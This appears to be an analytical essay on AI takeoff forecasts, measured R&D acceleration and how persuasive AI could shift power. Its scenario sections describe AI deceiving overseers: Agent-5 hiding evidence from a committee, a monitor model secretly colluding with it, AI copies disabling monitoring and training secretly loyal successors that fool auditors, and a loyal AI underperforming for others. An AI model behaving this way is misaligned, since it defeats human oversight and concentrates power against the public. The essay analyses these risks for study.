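*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power. This assumption rules out a runaway loop on a fixed supply of chips. Computing power and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so it is hard to tell from the historical data what would happen if one of them stopped growing.

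In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander replies to the objection by arguing that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast and companies added no chips, AI would still improve five times as fast. He accepts that experiments need computing power but thinks AI can get more out of the same chips, for example by thinking faster, which shortens the time between experiments. The *AI 2027* team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and Alexander expects such small gains to compound.

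The survey is weak evidence for compounding because the researchers were guessing about helpers they didn't have yet. "Somewhat faster" also describes only the first round of the feedback loop. Whether the second round is faster than the first depends on λ/β, which the survey didn't measure.

OpenAI's internal data suggest that bottlenecks do hold research back. Naam notes in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as before, and its engineers shipped about seven times as many lines of code. Yet researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each as the 2025 average. AI may explain only part of that increase, since OpenAI says its computing power also grew significantly. The company calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

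OpenAI later asked its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its people.

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. His estimate of the loop's strength comes from a period when humans directed nearly all the work, so it could be too low for AI that chooses its own experiments well.

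### How *AI 2027* and its successor forecast a takeoff

*AI 2027* does not try to measure λ and β. It asks how long human researchers would take to reach the next milestone without AI, and divides by how much AI speeds them up:

Time to the next milestone = time with humans alone / AI speed-up

The scenario calls the speed-up an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments, so it should already reflect any delays from a chip shortage. It covers only progress in algorithms, not growth in computing power.

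Suppose humans alone would need 3 years for one step and 10 years for the next. If AI makes research 6 times as fast during the first step and 20 times as fast during the second, each step takes six months, even though the second is more than three times as much work.

A high multiplier makes research reach its limits sooner but does not remove them. In the scenario's example, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year with human researchers. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would reach the limits in 5 to 10 years, AI would reach them in about 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

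The dates below come from the scenario and from AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with one of its main forecasters.

| Date | What happens in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | The newest model makes it 3 times as fast and is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to automating all coding |
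| End of 2027 | AI is superintelligent |
| 2028 | AI starts to build robots and factories on a large scale |

The step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. The team thought it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

The AI Futures Project later replaced this forecast with a three-stage model. The first stage, described earlier, ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI takes over "research taste", the judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Better taste might get around a shortage of chips, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs to run fewer of them. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it is superintelligent.

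The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* forecasts, partly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before then. When Lifland and colleagues fitted the model to METR's estimate for Anthropic, its median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, while a straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

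The team also tried a much simpler model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year if the software loop can keep accelerating without more chips. Whether it can is disputed, so the agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks. The team's forecast for 2027 also assumes no deliberate slowdown, and persuasion might determine whether one happens.

### Research acceleration measured in 2026

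Two companies' internal data now give some idea of how far the loop has progressed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the main result quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

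The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

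METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index might overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

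The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's figures applies to overall progress. If software normally supplies half of all progress and chips supply the other half at an unchanged rate, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI:

0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7

In *AI 2027*, the models of January 2027 speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 3. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the real speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured abilities are advancing more slowly than the scenario predicted. Both can be true, because AI can be less capable than predicted and still be improving faster than it was a year ago.

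Individual workers report gains far larger than a factor of 1.7. Anthropic, quoted by Naam, reports that its technical staff thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. The company estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used the strongest internal model said they were around 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence.

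The figures are roughly consistent, though. If the speed of overall progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold productivity gain doubles that speed, then a 12-fold gain multiplies it by about 1.6, which is close to 1.7. The match may be luck, but it suggests that most of the gain in individual workers' productivity does not carry over to the company's overall progress.

OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly. From March to October 2026, their success rate doubled on research tasks that took two to four hours and rose about 2.7-fold on tasks that took four to eight. OpenAI reports that success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

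OpenAI's overall progress seems to have accelerated less than Anthropic's. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts OpenAI's pace at 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods, but taken at face value they imply a speed-up of only 17%. OpenAI's researchers said humans had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them thought he was still better than AI at judging ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

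The November studies are a large improvement, but none of these measurements shows whether λ/β is above 1. Progress can speed up for a while even if ideas are getting harder to find too quickly for a lasting explosion, because research effort rises faster than software quality while AI takes over work from humans. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast the course of automated AI research.

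### What persuasion can change

Although persuasion does not appear in the growth equation, it can affect takeoff by bringing in money and computing power, getting permission to build and deploy, preventing laws or pauses, or influencing decisions inside AI companies.

**Money and computing power.** If an AI persuaded investors to pay for twice as many chips, its company could run twice as many AI researchers and experiments. With λ at 0.6, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, and a year's research would take eight months. But someone has to manufacture the chips and connect them to power, and persuasion does little to speed that up. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* also gives a reason to think money won't be scarce. In 2025, OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. If investors are already competing to fund AI companies, a more persuasive AI adds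 little.

**Permission to build and deploy.** Software research needs few new permits because it happens in data centres that companies already run, but power stations, chip factories and robot factories need many. Alexander's favourite example of a fast industrial project is Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber an hour. It had almost unlimited money and political support, and it could draw on Ford's existing staff and experience. A persuasive AI might win that kind of support in peacetime. Alexander also suggests that governments could set up special zones without the usual regulations, in which case the AI might have to persuade only whoever could create the zone, rather than every local authority.

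In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes how OpenAI has since published a measure of its pre-training progress, in the hope that companies can agree on common limits. An AI that could talk a few of these people into or out of such an agreement would affect the speed of takeoff without doing any research.

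Persuading a government to end a pause on AI development may speed up a takeoff by less than the length of the pause. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power these models used in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which replaced about 85% of the lost use. A law that restricted only the strongest models might likewise redirect research more than delay it, in which case persuading a government to repeal it would save little time. However, researchers may learn less from experiments on weaker models, so the restriction probably set research back by more than the 15% of the drop that other models did not replace.

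Alexander thinks a takeoff lasting about a year would be too fast for a public campaign or new safety laws. The outcome would then depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how strongly other employees objected. He also expects companies to release few new models during a takeoff, because they would rather use the computing power for research. If so, the most persuasive AI in the world would talk mostly to the company's own staff.

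Staff at AI companies already ask AI for advice all day, so a persuasive AI wouldn't have to compete for their attention as a campaign chatbot does. It could speed up research by arguing that a safety test was unnecessary or that a delayed training run should start now. It could also slow research if it was better at promoting its ideas than at coming up with good ones, because it would persuade the company to use scarce chips on bad experiments.

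### How much delay persuasion could remove

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose takeoff needs 12 months of technical work, followed by 12 months of political and industrial delay:

12 + 12 = 24 months

If persuasion halves the delay, the total falls by a quarter, from 24 months to 18, even though the research still takes 12 months. The saving depends heavily on the circumstances.

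| Circumstances | Total without persuasion | Total if persuasion halves the delay it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months of work, then 12 of delay | 24 months | 18 months |
| The same, but 6 months of the delay are construction time | 24 months | 21 months |
| 3 months of work, then 12 of delay | 15 months | 9 months |
| 12 months of work and 12 of delay at the same time | 12 months | 12 months |
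| 12 months of work, no permission needed | 12 months | 12 months |

The third row shows that persuasion matters more in relative terms when research is very fast, because politics then takes up most of the remaining time. But this holds only if the work has to wait for politics. If a company doesn't need permits, or can apply for them while its research continues, even perfect persuasion saves no time.

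In *AI 2027*, most of the industrial delay comes after AI becomes superintelligent, which is when takeoff ends. Persuasion could therefore greatly speed up the building of factories and robots without shortening takeoff. It would shorten takeoff only if AI needed outside help before becoming superintelligent, for instance because its company had run out of chips or a government had ordered it to stop.

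### When persuasion causes alarm

A persuasive AI might also lengthen the delay. For example, a year before takeoff, researchers might show that a model can talk most of the officials on a list into handing over passwords. If alarmed governments then demanded new tests and held up new data centres, and this lengthened the delay from 12 months to 24, the total would rise from 24 months to 36.

In this example, persuasion speeds up takeoff by six months if it works unnoticed and delays it by 12 if it causes alarm. On average, it would slow takeoff if the chance of alarm were above one in three. Whether people notice probably depends on the order in which the AI gains its abilities. An AI that is persuasive but not yet very capable at planning is more likely to get caught, and people would have time to react before it could do much else.

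Alarm about AI hacking offers a precedent for how persuasion could slow a takeoff. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Amodei's essay followed in September. Yet METR's study, which ran until late October, found Anthropic improving its models at about twice the old rate. So far the alarm has delayed companies by weeks, not years. None of these events was a response to persuasion, although AI was already more persuasive than champion debaters.

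Alarm can also lead governments to speed up AI development. Alexander predicted in 2025 that hacking would frighten people before biological weapons did, and that governments would come under intense pressure to step in. He did not expect this to help those who want a pause, because a government that fears an army of Chinese AI hackers has a reason to want its own. Superpersuasion could have the same effect. A president who learned that a rival country was close to building an AI that could win over his generals might demand faster development.

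### Whether *AI 2027* needs superpersuasion

Alexander thinks superpersuasion would speed up events in *AI 2027* because AI could use it before automating the economy, including to win support for its automation plans. But he also thinks the scenario would change little without superpersuasion. Going through the scenario in order is a way to test this judgement.

During 2027, the AI improves mostly inside one company's data centres. It needs computing power, which the company already has, and permission from managers who already want to go faster, so removing superpersuasion from this part of the scenario would change almost nothing.

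Then a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, after signs that the AI is working against them. A superpersuasive AI could affect this vote. But the slowdown would be short, since China is only a few months behind. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalls that the team tried to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe, but couldn't come up with a realistic one. Winning the vote would save the AI a few months at most. It would also decide which of the two endings happens, so persuasion here affects the course of takeoff much more than its pace.

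The AI needs people most during the industrial expansion of 2028. Alexander expects investors to be eager to fund it and the government to support it because of the race with China. He argues that if full automation means growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation means 25%, a country that hesitates for more than a year or so will fall hopelessly behind. Neither reason requires superpersuasion. He adds that superintelligent AI would be good at politics anyway, since politics is a skill that people can learn.

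The scenario has industry converting in about one year, compared with three for Willow Run, and Alexander admits he is sceptical that it could happen that fast. Superpersuasion might account for part of the difference by removing objections that would otherwise take months to settle. It couldn't speed up the physical construction, and takeoff would already be over by the time industry was converting.

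His judgement therefore holds within the scenario, but it depends on two of the scenario's assumptions. One is that the software loop can reach superintelligence without many more chips. If λ/β is below 1, as Naam's estimate implies, takeoff would depend on new data centres and power stations for years. AI would need the support of investors, regulators and voters throughout, and influence that builds slowly, such as AI companions' influence on their users, would have time to matter.

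The other assumption is that governments want to race. In late 2026 the US president opposes a slowdown, so a US AI company has little need for a superpersuasive AI to keep the government from interfering. A pause is more likely to come from the leading companies, because several of them say they support one. If they agreed to stop for six months and an AI talked them out of it, takeoff could arrive up to six months sooner. That is probably the largest effect persuasion could have on the speed of a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, and it would require changing the minds of perhaps a few dozen people.

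## How the order of capabilities changes who gains power

How much power persuasion brings depends partly on what else AI can already do. An AI that could persuade a president to do anything would still leave its owner dependent on other people to write the laws, run the ministries and command the army. If the same AI could also do research, break into computers and run an office, its owner would need far fewer people.

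The table compares three orders in which AI's skills might reach dangerous levels. Real progress overlaps more than this, but the simple cases make it easier to see who would benefit.

| What comes first | Who has persuasive AI | Whom they can use it on | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Many companies, campaigns and governments | Mostly the public | Rival persuaders, and time to adapt |
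| AI research | One or a few AI companies | Their own staff, then officials | Weaker AIs that monitor the strongest one |
| Hacking | AI companies, and officials with early access | Depends on who gets access | Tests and rules that governments introduced because of hacking |

### If persuasion comes first

In October 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return matters more than the day AI systems gain political control, which is when people tend to date an AI takeover. The point of no return comes earlier, when the people trying to reduce the danger can no longer do much about it.

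In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but rival developers will soon release their own and there is no time left to convince them of the risk. In another, AI is weak at everything except persuasion. Politics has become very tribal, and factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools, so they dominate the attention of governments and AI projects. As a result, nobody can get those governments and projects to take the danger seriously.

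A simple subtraction shows how persuasion could bring the point of no return forward:

Latest useful start = date the danger arrives − time needed to prevent it

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in January 2032, and governments need three years to agree on rules and enforce them. They have to start by January 2029. If persuasion tools make politics so hostile that the same rules take five years, governments have to start two years earlier, by January 2027, even though AI research has not sped up.

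A month later, in *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo described how public reasoning might get worse. He thought even small improvements in the tools could matter, such as software that makes a group's ideas spread 10% better. If each person passes an idea on to one other person on average, it reaches the same number of people in every round of sharing. At 1.1 people, each round reaches 10% more than the last, so the twentieth round after the first reaches 6.7 times as many people as the first.

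Large movements would gain the most from persuasion tools, because they have more money and data for building them, and the tools improve with use. Kokotajlo therefore expected fewer and more powerful ideologies. A reader replied that the number might stay the same while each ideology became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number. The leaders of the surviving ideologies would gain power if the number fell. If ideologies instead became harder to leave, possibly nobody would gain power, but people would find it harder to agree on anything, including rules for AI.

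Part of the post's title asked whether there could be an "AI takeover without AGI or agency". He later called that phrase a mistake too, and thought he had probably meant the point of no return. The correction clarifies the claim, because in the most likely version of this future, no AI takes over at first. People use persuasion tools on each other and on themselves, which leaves them unable to deal with the more capable AI that comes later.

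Cheap persuasion could also spread power more evenly. In the debater experiments, AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than random laypeople but only 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters. A small charity that relies on volunteers would therefore gain more from AI than a lobbying firm that employs champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues mention small charities and grassroots activists among the possible winners. But they point out that the companies that build the AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it, because those companies decide which positions it will argue for.

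This order leaves the most time to build defences, since AI can't yet do much else. Rival groups can respond with their own AI, and people can learn which sources have misled them. But true claims may not prevail. Kokotajlo doubted that they would, given how public debate has gone since the internet arrived. In the debater experiments, false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

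The argument is still mostly speculative. Kokotajlo's evidence that public reasoning had worsened was his own impression, and he gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools would matter more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. AI has had only small effects on elections so far, which gives no reason to raise that estimate.

### If AI research comes first

In *AI 2027*, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, better than the best human AI researchers in August, and superhuman at politics only in November. Agent-5, an AI built for AI research, gains its political skill as a by-product of learning so well that it can quickly teach itself other fields. By then, 400,000 copies are running inside one company, and almost nobody outside it can talk to them.

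A month earlier, in its closest decision, the committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-5's predecessor despite signs that it is working against them. Once Agent-5 arrives, it makes sure the committee never again sees evidence that would make the members stop. It has read the company's emails and messages, so it knows what would alarm or reassure them. They give it more and more autonomy. China's leader, frightened by the evidence that such AI is unsafe, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development. The US president turns him down after the company's leaders ask why he would stop when he is winning.

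In December, leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders get access to Agent-5, and nearly all of them talk to it for hours a day. It slants its advice a little and trades favours between them. This is probably the last month in the scenario in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control. The public doesn't get access until 2028, so that chance has probably passed before most voters talk to the AI.

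The defences fail because they depend on weaker AIs. The company uses three older models to monitor Agent-5, but two are obsolete and the third is secretly on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think Agent-5 could manage all this with only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. The committee's members are easy to persuade because they already want to continue. Agent-5 also controls much of the evidence they see and gives them useful advice. A human lobbyist in that position might do very well too.

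Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, uses the same timeline but has a person end up in charge:

1. In July 2027, the head of the leading AI company worries that the government will take it away from him. He discusses his options with a version of the AI that never refuses requests and keeps no logs.
2. In August, he tells a few compliant employees that he is secretly investigating spies, and they give him the access he needs. Copies of the AI then switch off some of the monitoring and train the company's future models to be secretly loyal to him.
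3. Later that year, the government sets up an oversight committee and removes his special access. When some members think about seizing more power for themselves, the AI, by now superhumanly persuasive, scares them off by exaggerating the risks.
4. In early 2028, the AI and the committee lobby the government to merge all US AI projects into one. Rival companies use their own AIs to check it for hidden loyalties, but it is capable enough to fool them.
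5. By late 2028, politicians of every kind rely on the AI for speeches and advice. It gives the chief executive better help than his rivals and tilts social media in his favour. An ally becomes president, and he rules from behind the scenes.

The chief executive has essentially won after the second step, before the AI uses any superhuman persuasion. AI research gives him control of the models, and persuasion then protects that control and extends it to the rest of society. Government oversight comes too late, though only by a few months.

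Kastner assumes that AI companies can make an AI loyal but can't reliably check whom it is loyal to, and he admits that these assumptions are in tension. He also assumes that one company is far ahead and that its leader wants to rule. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided AI itself doesn't take over first. Seizing power this way is also dangerous for the leader, because he couldn't tell a loyal AI from one that was only pretending until it turned on him.

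Readers of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* mostly questioned the final step. One doubted that subtle manipulation could multiply the chief executive's odds of success by more than about ten, which would raise a 2% chance to 17%. The reader compared the AI to TikTok, which he thought could never have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power without the losers noticing. He dropped much of this objection after learning that Agent-5 was supposed to be "wildly superhuman" at politics, but it still applies to a weaker AI.

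Another reader pointed out that much research shows how to nudge large groups, but none shows how to get a particular person to do a particular thing. The debater experiments have the same gap, since they measured average shifts among volunteers. Kastner replied that the AI might need only the skill of a top human politician if it also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over them all. The chief executive also starts out rich and prominent.

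Even if the objections are right, they don't affect the second step. A chief executive whose AI was poor at politics might never become popular, but he would still control the models that everyone depended on. Kastner mentions that the executive could probably use hidden flaws in the military's autonomous weapons to stage a coup instead.

### If hacking comes first

Hacking is easier to demonstrate and to defend against than persuasion. A researcher can prove that a program is vulnerable by breaking into it, and its developers can then fix the flaw for everyone who installs the update. If an AI talks an official into something, he will usually think he changed his mind on his own, and no comparable fix would protect other officials.

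In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expected hacking to cause alarm before biological weapons did because AI was improving especially quickly at coding, a hacker needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He thought this order would make people safer from biological weapons, because some rules for AI might already exist by the time AI could help make such weapons. The same reasoning could apply to persuasion.

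Governments intervened, though more gently than he expected. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic initially gave access only to a small group of organisations. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April, and the administration sped up its work on an executive order.

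Officials considered requiring government approval of new models, and one draft gave agencies 90 days to test each model. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Donald Trump called off the signing of the order in late May, partly because he feared it would hold the US back against China. The version he signed on 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit their strongest models for up to 30 days before release, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Even so, Rozen (2026), in *Trump signs AI executive order amid security fears*, describes the order as a change from Trump's earlier hands-off approach.

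Alexander had predicted that AI companies would end up controlled like uranium miners, and that governments would restrict openly available models until they were sure nobody could use them for hacking. The June order did neither, but it did get agencies to build tests, recruit specialists and make agreements with AI companies. Agencies could reuse this work if persuasion became alarming, though they would first have to write new tests. The current ones cover cybersecurity, so a model that was superhuman only at persuasion could pass them without anyone noticing that ability.

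The order also gives officials more influence over access. Participating companies let agencies test a model before other partners get it, and the agencies help choose those partners. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned in the Tom's Hardware report that the government could use this against companies it was in conflict with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

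Stricter rules could also concentrate power among companies. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called for mandatory testing on the day of the order, and notes that this would favour large, well-funded developers. If AI becomes dangerous at hacking first, some defences may be ready when persuasion becomes dangerous, but only a few officials and companies may have access to the most persuasive models.

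### Persuading a few people instead of the public

*Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI that wanted power could start by persuading the heads of AI companies, and might not need to persuade the public. Company heads may be easier to win over than most people because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are fond of what they helped create. Convincing just one of them would give the AI a lot of leverage. The company's models could hide spyware in the code they write, which runs almost everywhere, and its chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people.

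Targeting a few people avoids two of the main problems with mass persuasion. The AI doesn't have to compete for attention if its targets already ask it for advice, and its effect doesn't always have to last. If a person votes tomorrow and can't easily reverse the decision, it hardly matters if their new opinion fades within months.

We can test the argument with a committee of ten, like the one in *AI 2027*. An AI has to persuade at least two of the six people in the majority to overturn a 6–4 vote, and at least six of the ten to overturn a unanimous one. The table assumes that the AI has the same chance of persuading each person, that these chances are independent and that nobody switches the other way.

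| Chance of persuading each person | Chance of overturning a 6–4 vote | Chance of overturning a 10–0 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 58% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 38% |

The last two rows roughly match how often human persuaders and AI, respectively, won over opponents of a policy in the debater experiments. On these numbers, an AI slightly better than good human persuaders would usually overturn a close vote, but a human lobbyist would also do so more often than not. AI's advantage is proportionally much larger when opinion starts out one-sided, where AI raises the chance of success about eightfold.

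Real committee members would be harder to persuade, because they have staff, rivals and years of practice at dealing with lobbyists. They also talk to each other, which could help the AI if the first member it convinces persuades the rest, or ruin its chances if someone notices that it has told each of them something different.

The argument is weaker when a plan needs many people to cooperate. Suppose a chief executive wants to put spyware into his company's products, and ten engineers and managers each have an 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all ten agree is 0.8^10, or 11%, and anyone who refuses might tell a journalist. If AI does most of the work and only two people have to agree, the chance rises to 64%.

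Slightly superhuman persuasion is therefore most dangerous if AI can automate AI research first, because AI will by then have replaced many of the people who could refuse to cooperate. If persuasion comes first, a convinced chief executive still has to get his plan past engineers, managers and a board, so persuading him may achieve much less than the argument implies.

### Exclusive access to the best models

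Persuasive AI gives its owner less of an advantage if everyone else has it too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that different groups could keep each other in check if AI abilities in persuasion, strategic planning, hacking and weapons design were widely available. The danger is that only a few people will have the best versions.

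Forethought expects access to the strongest AI models to narrow in two ways. The number of leading AI projects may fall as training costs rise, as automated AI research speeds up the leader more than its rivals, or as governments merge projects for security. Within each project, fewer people may have access to the strongest models. Companies need to give researchers access today, but they could withdraw it once AI does the research. They may also keep dangerous capabilities from most employees while making an exception for the chief executive or a head of state.

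Safety measures can therefore make the problem worse. If a company kept a model from the public because it was dangerously persuasive, ordinary fraudsters couldn't use it, but neither could journalists, opposition parties or courts that wanted to check what the company was doing. In April 2025, when Forethought published the report, companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not know such a model existed.

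The faster AI improves, the more a delay in access matters. At the current pace, a three-month delay leaves outsiders behind by less than one doubling of METR's time horizon. In *AI 2027*, AI makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week by September 2027, so the same delay would leave them behind by about 13 years of progress at the old rate. Openly available models would be little help if, as Alexander assumes, they trail the leaders by a year or two, which is about as long as the scenario's whole takeoff.

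Competition between companies may offer better protection. *AI 2027* and Kastner both assume a single company with a clear lead, but several were competing for first place at the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a future in which two rivals are only a month behind the leader. At the pace in *AI 2027*, a month would still equal about four years of ordinary progress, but such close rivals would be much more likely to spot a hidden loyalty than the weaker auditors in Kastner's story.

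People who use the same AI may also get unequal help from it. Forethought points out that a secretly loyal AI could give its master full help while deliberately doing worse work for everyone else. Two senators might use the same assistant to prepare for a debate, and only one would get its best arguments. Sharing one company's model more widely wouldn't solve this.

Forethought recommends checking models for secret loyalties, giving several independent groups access to the strongest models, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers would make sense for political advice too. If a government and its opposition relied on different companies' models, it would be harder to steer both in the same direction, and each could ask its own AI to look for flaws in what the other side's AI had written.

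Persuasion is most useful to a coup plotter while he still depends on other people. Coups have always needed soldiers who obey and civil servants who keep working. Forethought worries most that AI could replace both with machines loyal to one person, who would then no longer need to persuade anyone. If AI research leads quickly to military robots, a plotter may need superhuman persuasion only briefly, to get officials to buy the robots and put the wrong person in command of them.

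### The order so far

AI has already passed an important threshold in each of the three areas. Each date below marks when researchers began testing AI, a company acted or an evaluator published its results.

| Date | What happened | Who could use the AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Tests began in which AI beat expert persuaders in text conversation | Almost anyone, since the models were publicly available |
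| April 2026 | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Selected organisations |
| November 2026 | METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before | Anthropic's staff, in the case of its best models |

Persuasion came first by test date, but AI may have surpassed the debaters months before anyone tested it, and it was already helping with research before METR measured the effect. The three thresholds also differ in difficulty. Out-arguing a debating champion in a chat window is a narrower achievement than doubling a company's pace of research. If the persuasion threshold were a lasting change in how people vote, persuasion would come last, because nobody has shown that AI can cause one.

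This is probably why persuasion's early arrival has given the owners of persuasive AI so little power. Kokotajlo's argument about public reasoning requires something like level 3, with large and lasting effects outside experiments, and AI has so far reached only level 2. The early arrival of level 2 is also weak evidence about when level 3 will arrive, because level 3 depends on how many people talk to an AI, for how long, and how much they trust it. Faster AI research can't shorten the time it takes to form a long relationship.

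However, a new model could use the friendships people already have with AI assistants. Millions of people have talked to the same assistants for years, and the companies that run them can replace the underlying model overnight. If a research breakthrough produced a much more persuasive model, a company could give it to users who already trusted the old one. Level 3 could then arrive suddenly, and that company would gain the most from it.

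Level 4 is different because nobody knows whether it is possible. If it is, the acceleration at Anthropic makes it more likely that superpersuasion will first appear in an unreleased model, as in *AI 2027*, and that only a few people will know about it. Anthropic has already had unreleased models that were better than any public one. AI's early win over the debaters is a poor reason to expect level 4 soon. AI seems to have won mostly by fitting more claims into the conversation, and an official deciding whether to betray his country probably doesn't lack information.

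## Thresholds that trigger safety rules

If superpersuasion first appears in an unreleased model, the first protection against it will be the developer's own safety policy. To work, such a policy needs a defined capability, a test for it, a margin for error, and a response the company has promised in advance. No major developer has published all four for persuasion.

### From a test to a response

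Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the level at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody added safeguards. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", low enough that a model should trigger the alert before it can reach the critical level between two full assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the danger still looks distant, it may just move the alert threshold.

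OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, so it promised that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had.

Both companies need a margin because a test can miss part of what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to prompt the same model or connect it to better tools.

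### Persuasion in the policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, included a threshold for persuasion. A model would reach the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which is close to superpersuasion. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the persuasion category that month. It also abolished the low and medium levels for every risk, saying they had played no practical part in its work.

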